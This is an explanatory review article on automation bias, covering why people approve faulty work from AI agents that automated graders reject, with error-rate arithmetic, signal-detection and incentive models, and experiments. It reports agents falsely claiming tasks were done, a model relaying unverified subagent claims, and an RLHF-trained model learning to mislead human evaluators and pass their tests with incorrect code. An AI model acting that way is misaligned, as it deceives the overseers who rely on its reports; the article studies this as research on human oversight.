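# Automation bias in human verification: when reviewers accept AI-produced work that automated graders reject

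## What it means for a person to accept work that an automated check rejects

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the same output from another source, and so to miss its errors or adopt them. Research on it began in aviation and healthcare, which relied on automated aids early. AI agents have widened its scope. These are language models with access to tools such as a file editor or a database, and they hand over finished work, such as a change to a program, a financial model or a customer's refund. An automated grader, a program that passes or fails work without a person, often checks the result. A reviewer, the person who decides whether to accept the work, may check it too. Sometimes the reviewer accepts work that the grader rejects.

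*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent had to write a Python function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. The researchers arranged for the agent to deliver a version with `<=` where `<` belonged, so it merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. Participants had to run pre-merge checks whose contents they could not read. The function passed these checks, but it fails a test with two back-to-back classes. Eleven of the twelve people who received this version handed it in with the fault still there. On average, the twelve rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4.08 out of 5, although the instructions had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Across all six tasks in the experiment, participants left 43 of 71 such silent defects in place, and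 in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

### Kinds of automated grader

The faulty function passed one automated check but would have failed another, so a grader's verdict means little to a reader who doesn't know what the grader tests.

For code, the usual grader is a test suite. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues, describes the standard procedure. A script applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the code base and runs tests that were withheld from the agent. The issue counts as resolved only if every test that should newly pass does so and every test that must keep passing still does. These tests check the program's behaviour only on the inputs they include, so they can miss faults on other inputs. They also accept code that works but that nobody would want to maintain. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026),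 the evaluation organisation METR had software maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed such tests. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some because they did not solve the problem. Deliberately searching for counterexamples can catch more faults, but as *SWE-Proof* notes, failing to find any does not establish that the code is correct.

An end-state check compares the database or file system after the agent has finished with the state that the task called for. It suits tasks meant to change something. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, while the database holds no record of either. An end-state check catches this because it does not use the agent's message. It also does not examine the steps the agent took.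 Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani summarises, found procedural violations, such as a skipped policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an end-state check had passed on a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

Much office work has no single right end state, so developers have a language model grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria that the model marks as met or unmet. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four such graders on 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks. The graders differed in what they could inspect. One read the full record of the agent's actions but never opened the files the agent had produced. Another worked from text extracted from the changed documents, which loses the formulas in a spreadsheet and the layout of a slide. A third, which the researchers designed, ran inside the agent's environment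 and opened the files in their native formats.

Advani found that language models judging customer-service transcripts scored a run 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it contained confident phrases such as "successfully processed", regardless of what had happened in the database. Human reviewers may well be misled by the same phrases, in which case their agreement with a model grader is no evidence that the work is good.

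### Four outcomes and three error rates

Crossing the reviewer's verdict with the grader's gives four cells.

| | Grader passes the work | Grader rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Both approve, though both may have missed a fault | Either the reviewer has let a fault through or the grader is wrong |
| **Reviewer turns down** | Either the reviewer has found something outside the grader's coverage or the reviewer is wrong | Both disapprove |

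METR's study measured both kinds of disagreement between human reviewers and automated tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a code base that someone must approve before they are merged). They would have refused about half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and approved a patch for only one issue. This sample was small and not random. METR counted the one approval as an error by the tests, whereas a study of automation bias would have counted it as an error by the maintainer. The results alone don't show which classification is right.

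A reviewer's false-accept rate is the share of incorrect work they accept, and their false-reject rate is the share of correct work they reject. Calculating either rate requires knowing which work is correct. When researchers have only the grader's verdicts, they can calculate the apparent false-accept rate, which is the share of grader-rejected work that a reviewer accepts. This rate is not corrected for the grader's own errors.

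Suppose that an agent hands in 100 pieces of work and 70 are correct. A reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones, which makes 63, and 50% of the incorrect ones, which makes 15. The false-reject rate is 10% and the false-accept rate is 50%. Among the accepted pieces, the share that is wrong is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or about 19%. In general, if *p* is the share of submissions that are correct, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate, then

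share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

The share of accepted work that is wrong depends as much on the quality of the submissions as on the reviewer. If the agent improves until 90% of its work is correct, a reviewer with the same habits will accept a batch in which about 6% of the work is wrong. If only 40% of the agent's work is correct, 45% of the accepted work will be wrong.

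Overall accuracy does not show most of this. The reviewer in the example makes the right decision 78 times in 100 (63 correct acceptances and 15 correct refusals). A stricter colleague who accepts 51 of the 70 correct pieces and 3 of the 30 incorrect ones also makes 78 right decisions, but under 6% of the work the colleague accepts is wrong, compared with 19% for the reviewer. Even a reviewer who never looks at the work can still score well. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, human experts judged 66.3% of the criteria to be met, so a grader that always answers "met" is right 66.3% of the time and catches no failures.

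The same thing happens with real reviewers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. Half of the assertions were correct. The programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions (false rejects) and accepted 51% of the incorrect ones (false accepts). Their average accuracy was about 62%, but on the incorrect assertions they did no better than chance. They were about equally confident on both kinds.

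The rate at which a reviewer agrees with a grader has the same defect as accuracy, and the grader's mistakes also distort it. In the earlier example of 100 pieces of work, the grader might reject all 30 incorrect pieces and 7 of the correct ones. If the reviewer treats those 7 like any other correct work, the apparent false-accept rate is about 58%, although the true rate is 50%. The apparent rate can also be too low, because the calculation leaves out incorrect work that the grader passes.

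Published figures do not always follow these definitions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures, which it reports as a false positive rate of about 0.27. That number is the share of accepted work that is wrong, so it corresponds to the 19% above. Calculating a false-accept rate would also require the number of failures that the annotators caught.

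### Automation bias and what resembles it

A high false-accept rate shows that bad work gets through, but not that automation bias is the reason. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine has not flagged it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine when it is wrong.

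*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. They also acted on false alerts. Both kinds of error also occur in the review of AI work. Omission errors begin with assumptions like that of a participant in the class-times experiment, who told Dissanayake and colleagues that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", referring to the pre-merge check and some other test cases. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives an example of a commission error, in which a reviewer lets an agent's duplicated routine into the code base.

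Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a system less closely because it has usually been right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, also links complacency to competing tasks. Complacency develops only once a system has a track record, whereas automation bias may lead a person to over-credit the first piece of machine work they ever see. Dissanayake and colleagues found a possible sign of complacency. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct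 task in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Other reviewers cannot judge the work. In the same experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 17% among beginners in Python to 57% among advanced programmers. A beginner who misses a boundary error in an agent's code would quite possibly miss it in a classmate's, and may sensibly defer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an earlier study in which people with a chatbot had beaten both unaided people and the chatbot alone on factual questions. They suggest that the gain probably came partly from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise going with the model. This rule is a reasonable way to get answers, but it is worthless as a check on the model because the reviewer defers exactly where they know less than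 the model does. A reviewer who follows it will accept errors even without any special trust in machines.

Finally, the reviewer may be right to accept the work because the grader is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one widely used coding benchmark are broken, some because the tests require details that the task never mentioned and so can reject sound patches.

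Separating automation bias from all of these requires an experiment in which reviewers judge the same work under different labels, with some told that a machine produced it and others that a person did. Any difference in the false-accept rate then comes from the label, since the faults, their difficulty and the reviewers' skill are the same in both groups. The experiment should also measure the false-reject rate, which will fall if a label makes reviewers more lenient about everything but need not fall if it stops them from looking for faults. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), a controlled experiment on repairs to vulnerable code, found that knowing where a patch came from influenced people's judgement regardless of its technical characteristics. But a label can also make reviewers harsher, and only greater leniency toward incorrect work counts as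 automation bias.

By this standard, most of the figures above don't measure the bias itself. The class-times experiment had no version in which participants believed that a human colleague had written the code. The prescribing study compared software with no software, which isolates the effect of bad advice but doesn't show whether bad advice from a senior pharmacist would have had the same effect. METR did not tell its maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each patch, so an AI label can hardly explain their verdicts, though some may have guessed. It did tell them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which is another kind of endorsement by a machine.

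### Who says that the work is complete

Work usually reaches a reviewer with a claim, from the person or AI agent responsible for it, that it is finished and meets the requirements. This claim is self-attested completeness. Objective correctness is whether the work does meet the requirements, by a standard that does not depend on the opinion of whoever produced or approved it. For code, that standard is usually approximated by a set of hidden tests, which neither the producer nor the reviewer can see. One reason to hide them is that a model can learn to pass evaluators' tests with incorrect code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained on human ratings wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests evaluators had written for them, even where it passed fewer of the benchmark's original tests than it had before that training.

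The person who attests that work is correct may be the one who did it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports on 76 developers who had 25 minutes for a series of programming subtasks. Thirty-two reached the last subtask, and ten got everything right. Developers with AI assistants rated their satisfaction with their solutions at 3.06 on average, against 1.57 for those without. Their higher satisfaction was partly justified, because they also completed more of each task, but reaching the last subtask was plainly a poor indicator of correctness. Reviewers also attest to work when they approve it, and the confidence ratings that Dissanayake and colleagues collected are numerical attestations of this kind.

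Increasingly, the agent is the first to claim that the work is done. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani examined, 616 ended with a message asserting success. The share was only 3% in the one domain where a simulated user could independently check the state of the system. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 110 claims that overstated how complete the work was. In one, the agent reported "Done" after merging changes, passing 225 tests and pushing a branch. Those details, which a hurried reader might check, were all true, but the pull request tracked a different branch, so the requested change never reached it.

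Such claims can also pass from one agent to another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A person who approves the work because of a claim relayed this way vouches for something that no one, at any stage, has checked against the work.

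## Theories of why reviewers let failing work through

Researchers have proposed four kinds of theory to explain why reviewers approve faulty work. A reviewer may have stopped looking closely (attention), applied a lenient standard (signal detection), decided that checking was not worth the effort (incentives), or been unable to judge the work (plausibility). Several of these explanations may be true of the same reviewer in the same session. The theories differ on whether the reviewer made a mistake, and they predict different effects from changing the session length, the pay, the reviewer's expertise or the label on the work.

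### Attention

Before 2010, researchers typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in one model centred on attention. People with several tasks have to take attention away from something, and a source that has been right so far seems the safest choice. When that source errs, they may miss the error even if the evidence is in plain view, because they are no longer paying close attention.

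On this account, a reviewer should catch most faults at first, miss more as the system builds up a good record or as other tasks compete for attention, and recover after a visible failure. Knowing the subject should do little to prevent these misses. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed silent defects more often just after the agent had visibly failed, which fits this account. A study of 181 professional recruiters who judged 44 job applications with AI help also fits. According to Ethan Mollick's summary of the study, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI.

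Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tried to produce the effect directly. They had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three incorrect ones, but this made no difference. Three items are a short track record, so the result is stronger evidence against an effect of quick first impressions than against complacency that builds up over weeks.

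A harder problem for the attention account is that the work remains available while the reviewer checks it. Classic vigilance experiments used fleeting signals, whereas medical images remain on screen until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A pull request also remains available during review. Someone watching a radar screen can miss a blip because of a two-second lapse, but a reviewer who misses a fault in a document has also decided to stop reading it, and attention alone does not explain that decision.

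### Signal detection and rare errors

Signal detection theory treats review as a decision under noise. Each piece of work leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty work arouses more of it on average than sound work, but the two overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything above a threshold called the criterion. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). It captures the ability to tell good work from bad, while the criterion captures the willingness to say yes. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, then

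*d′* = *z*(share of incorrect work rejected) − *z*(false-reject rate).

The programmers whom Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6, where 0 is guessing. They leaned towards accepting assertions, but correcting that bias would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. They let incorrect assertions through mainly because they couldn't see the faults. Detection also depends on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

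Rare faults raise the criterion, which is how suspicious work must look before a reviewer rejects it. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best criterion lets through 23% of faults if half of the work is faulty, and 89% if one piece in twenty is. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but when faults are scarce, most of the work that looks a little suspicious is sound, and rejecting it would cause more mistakes than it prevented. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless rejection, the best criterion for the one-in-twenty case lets through 37% of faults.

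People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the prevalence of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%, and few AI agents fail that rarely. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, and a good agent may well have an error rate of 10% or less.

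The same paper describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including searching in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. A changed criterion would have both effects, whereas a better ability to recognize targets would have reduced both misses and false alarms.

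Not everyone accepts that a shift in the criterion causes the low prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes the effect in some circumstances to a motor habit, in which people press "absent" so often that they press it too soon. An "approve" button could create the same habit. If it did, letting reviewers undo the click would help, but it would not help if their standard had slipped. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes which internal threshold is responsible when people search moving displays. A more general objection is that *d′* and the criterion describe a pattern of errors without explaining why anyone has that criterion, which would require an account of what reviewers want.

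### The cost of checking

Checking takes effort, so it's worth asking when it pays. Let *p* be the chance that the work is right, *d* the chance that inspection finds a fault if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed fault and *c* the cost of checking. Approving the work unseen has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Inspecting it costs *c* and still misses a fraction 1 − *d* of the faults, for an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Inspection is therefore the cheaper course when

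(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With *d* = 0.6, *L* = 200 and *c* = 5, a reviewer should inspect only when *p* is below about 0.958. The expected saving from inspecting is 6 when *p* is 0.95, which exceeds *c*, but only 2.4 when *p* is 0.98.

When the AI's accuracy is 0.95, the reviewer inspects its work, and 2 pieces in 100 go out faulty. At 0.96 the reviewer stops inspecting, and 4 in 100 do. The more accurate AI therefore leads to twice as many faults getting through. The false-accept rate rises from 40% to 100%, which on its own would make the reviewer look complacent, but the total cost per piece, counting both faults and checking, falls from 9 to 8.

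Skipping checks can therefore be rational rather than biased. The rule does not depend on who or what produced the work, so a reviewer who applies it equally to an AI agent and to a colleague with the same record is not favoring the machine. The reviewer is biased if they believe *p* is higher than the evidence warrants because a machine did the work. If the true *p* is 0.90 and the reviewer thinks it is 0.98, approving everything costs 20 per piece, when inspecting would have cost 13. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. A better AI always improves their joint output if the worker judges its ability accurately, but if the worker overrates it, there is a range in which a better AI makes that output worse. Such errors can last because a reviewer who has stopped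 checking also stops learning what *p* is.

The rule also ignores sound work that inspection wrongly rejects. If the reviewer in the example rejected 10% of sound work, at a cost of 20 each time, inspection would no longer be worthwhile even at 0.95. Another simplification is that the rule treats checking as all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial briefs caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If people get similar returns from effort, a quick look will often be worthwhile when a full inspection is not, and we would expect reviewers to skim.

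In most workplaces, the employer bears most of *L* and has to pay reviewers for vigilance it cannot observe. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each piece that turns out right. Inspection raises the reviewer's chance of earning it by only (1 − *p*)*d*, so the bonus must be at least *c* / [(1 − *p*)*d*] to make inspecting worth the effort. In the example, that is 167 at *p* = 0.95, 417 at 0.98 and over 8,000 at 0.999. A reviewer who never looked would still collect the bonus nearly every time. At *p* = 0.95, the employer would pay about 160 per piece for checks that save it 6.

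Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They prove that any payment based only on measured accuracy, including payment by spot checks or by agreement with other reviewers, must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. An employer able to charge reviewers 200 for each missed fault would restore the original rule at modest expense, but few employees would sign such a contract. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may instead delay adoption, do without human oversight and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

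Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. In the example above, if 5% of the pieces contain a planted error, a bonus of 167 per catch is enough. This costs the employer about 5 per piece, however good the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without checking. Evidence from visual search suggests some caution. Bursts of extra targets led to false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

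Incentives can change how often people accept an AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people classify distorted images, either accepting an AI's answer or solving the task themselves. When paid only for correct answers, participants accepted the AI's answer about half of the time. A bonus for correct independent answers cut this to 13%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%, and many participants submitted the AI's answer as their own to collect the bonus. When the bonus applied only to cases where the AI's confidence was low, accuracy rose to 65.3%.

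In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), too, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. But Beck and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found no consistent effect of bonuses. They did find that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. The evidence for the influence of effort is therefore firmer than the evidence for the influence of reward, perhaps because reviewers feel the effort at once and can only guess at the chance of a fault.

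### Plausibility

Reviewers who could not have produced an answer themselves have to judge it by signs such as clear organisation and a confident tone. These signs are informative when a person wrote the answer, because someone who writes fluently about contract law has usually studied it. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines a related mistake, in which people predict how well an AI will do a task from what makes the task easy or hard for humans. A person who can solve hard problems can count the letters in a word, but capable language models have failed to count the r's in "strawberry".

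In signal detection terms, this reviewer has a *d′* near zero and tends to accept. More time or money will not help unless the reviewer uses it to run a real test. Recchia and colleagues had freelancers assess a model's answers on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and let them research the questions online. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

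The account doesn't easily explain why experts miss errors in work they understand. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though doctors can write such messages themselves. Signs of diligence also don't always reassure reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI reviewers and found that a detailed record of having verified everything made some of them reject more correct work, while they caught as many errors as before. People may react differently. It may also be sensible for reviewers to defer when they cannot judge the work, like the Python beginners in the class-times experiment.

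### Telling the accounts apart

The four accounts make different predictions about a reviewer's misses, or false accepts.

| | Longer session | Bonus per fault caught | More expertise | AI label on identical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | More misses, especially after a run of good work | Little change if lapses are involuntary | Little protection | More misses if machines have a good record |
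| **Signal detection** | No change unless faults come to seem rarer | Fewer misses, more false rejects | Fewer errors of both kinds | Misses and false rejects move in opposite directions |
| **Incentives** | More misses as effort becomes more tiring | Fewer misses, more time spent | More inspection, because checking is quicker and finds more | Matters only through beliefs about *p* |
| **Plausibility** | No change | No change without a better way to check | Far fewer misses | Matters only if polish counts differently in a machine's work |

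In experiments that plant dangerous requests among an AI agent's approval prompts, reviewers catch fewer of them as the session goes on. This could happen because their attention wanders or because checking comes to feel like more effort. Introducing a bonus late in the session would help distinguish the two. If catches recovered at once, the reviewers had been able to check but had chosen not to. Making reviewers answerable for their mistakes, as accountability experiments do, is another way to raise the *L* they personally face.

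An experiment should also record false rejects and the time spent on each piece. If reviewers miss more faults but also reject sound work less often, and take as long as before, their criterion for accepting work has probably loosened. If they spend less time and become worse at telling good work from bad, they are probably inspecting the work less carefully. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found signs of this second pattern in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Less effort need not mean too much trust in the AI, since the same people gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Moehring's study of radiologists, described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, also found that they gave the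 AI too little weight.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the strongest predictor of performance was attitude towards AI, measured at least a week beforehand. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate. If attitude reflects a belief about how often AI is wrong, the criterion and the inspection rule can each explain this result, but plausibility alone cannot. However, attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

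## Experiments in which people judge AI answers with a known truth

Researchers usually measure false-accept rates directly by showing people an AI's answers to a benchmark, a set of questions with an answer key, and counting people's mistakes separately for right and wrong answers. The rates vary widely. In one experiment, groups of three people accepted about one in ten unsafe plans for a household robot. In another, students switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more than nine times in ten after talking to a chatbot that had been right until then. The rates seem to depend heavily on how the AI presents its answer, what the person could have worked out alone, and whether anyone tells them afterwards that they were wrong.

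### Short checks of reading answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether a common training method makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model that predicts such ratings, and train the first model to score well with the second. A wrong answer that sounds right may therefore score as well as a correct one. The researchers had people judge answers the model gave before and after this training, without telling them which version had produced each one.

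The reading task used 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each participant saw a question about a passage from the QuALITY benchmark, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it would take most readers around 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from three to five people per question who had worked without a time limit.

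For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program solved a problem from the APPS benchmark. They could write test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, 34 per problem on average. On both tasks, participants earned more for correct judgements.

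The reading task appears twice in the results because the researchers tried two sources of ratings: judgements of arguments like those in the task, and general preferences from users of a chatbot comparison site. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitates a reviewer who tries a couple of simple inputs.

| | False-accept rate, before → after training | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before → after |
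|---|---|---|
| **Reading, task-specific ratings** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| **Reading, general ratings** | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| **Programs** | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-accept rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one case and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the other. The paper's summary gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 60%. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise.

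Less effort cannot explain the rise in errors either. Participants used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. With the task-specific ratings, they were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The programming result is less certain because it depends on ten students and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

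However, the training had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the model did not have the information needed to answer. The reward models that stood in for human raters were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. A model trained this way can do little better than guess and support its guess with invented quotations. When they ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

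They then repeated the reading experiment with general ratings, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model that could read a text of that length, and had it reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy now rose with its reward, the opposite of the original result. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but did not fall further as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text. The original authors replied that truncation is common in training software and that withholding the story imitates raters with no time to check it. That may be true of some raters, but the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

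The critics did not repeat the part with human participants, and their objection does not affect those measurements. Given three minutes and a long passage, participants accepted between 41% and 47% of wrong answers from the untrained model, and between 65% and 70% from the trained model, whose arguments were more consistent and whose invented evidence was more convincing. However, the figures are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments. The programming result is less clear. The code also cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect, but they did not redo that experiment.

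### Why AI help can leave accuracy unchanged

Reviewers may also see an AI's suggestions while they form their own view. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people. They recruited participants from a pool of workers for AI tasks on the study-recruitment site Prolific and paid them for sessions of about an hour. The paper mentions no time limit per question. Across eight sets of questions, participants judged, for example, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and which of several statements about a culture was true. The researchers took the correct answers from existing keys or original sources, and used a set only if they judged at least 90% of its labels to be accurate. They also excluded sets on which a model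 already scored above 70%, so the AI was wrong on roughly a third of the questions.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. A third group had help from Google's Gemini, which split the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the answer for that condition.

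Overall accuracy barely moved. The groups scored 62.5% alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The picture changes when the questions that the AI itself got right and wrong are counted separately. (The "AI right" column follows from the paper's other figures.)

| | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone, split by Sonnet's answers** | 62.5% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
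| **With Sonnet's candidates** | 61.7% | 83.6% | 20.6% |
| **Alone, split by Gemini's answers** | 62.5% | 77.6% | 36.2% |
| **With Gemini's subtasks** | 64.5% | 89.1% | 21.8% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions and wrong on 34.7%. Accuracy rose 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, which added 0.653 × 7.3, or about 4.8 points, to overall accuracy. It fell 16.1 points on the questions Sonnet got wrong, which subtracted 0.347 × 16.1, or about 5.6 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell 0.8 points, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Gemini was right on 63.4% of questions, and the same calculation gives a gain of 7.3 points in overall accuracy, a loss of 5.3 and a net gain of 2.0.

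This is a poor trade for a person whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because most of the gain comes from agreeing with answers that the AI had right anyway. The share of all questions on which the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with it. A system that always chose correctly between the person's unaided answer and the AI's could have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried to build one, for example by comparing the confidence of the two, but across 260 configurations even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better of the two sources.

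The figures for wrong AI answers only approximate false-accept rates, because a person can miss the right answer without choosing the AI's. The robot questions come closer, since the only choices were to carry out the task or refuse it. Groups without AI help approved 10.3% of the unsafe detailed plans, compared with 18.8% for those given Sonnet's candidates and 15.1% for those given Gemini's subtasks. The groups with help also approved more of the safe plans, which would be expected if they had become more willing to approve plans in general.

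Sonnet's suggestions misled people even though the researchers had hidden its ranking. On the deception questions, when its top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these questions, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend". The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is a man, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest, although the list included the correct reading with a reason for it.

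Gemini's method asked people to supply the parts that the model was unsure of, which should have protected independent judgement better. But on the questions about culture, the model had filled in 96% of the parts before anyone saw them, so people were mostly reviewing a chain of the model's own conclusions.

Shi and colleagues caution that these differences are not estimates of the assistance's causal effect. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. All of the unaided judgements about robots came from only 11 people. Sonnet always provided the candidates and Gemini always provided the subtasks, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. On one set of factual questions, the assistants could not search the web while the versions used for comparison could, and accuracy with Sonnet's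 candidates fell by 26.3 points.

The researchers also describe two mistakes they found and corrected. In older data, unaided groups on one set of questions had about seven members instead of three, which made them look more accurate. On another set, the researchers' software had silently discarded 25.8% of unaided answers for formatting reasons, but almost none from people using Gemini's subtasks. Errors like these could easily produce an overall difference of a point or two. The fall of 14 to 16 points on wrong AI answers is harder to dismiss, particularly since it appeared with both methods, but differences in who took part could still explain some of it.

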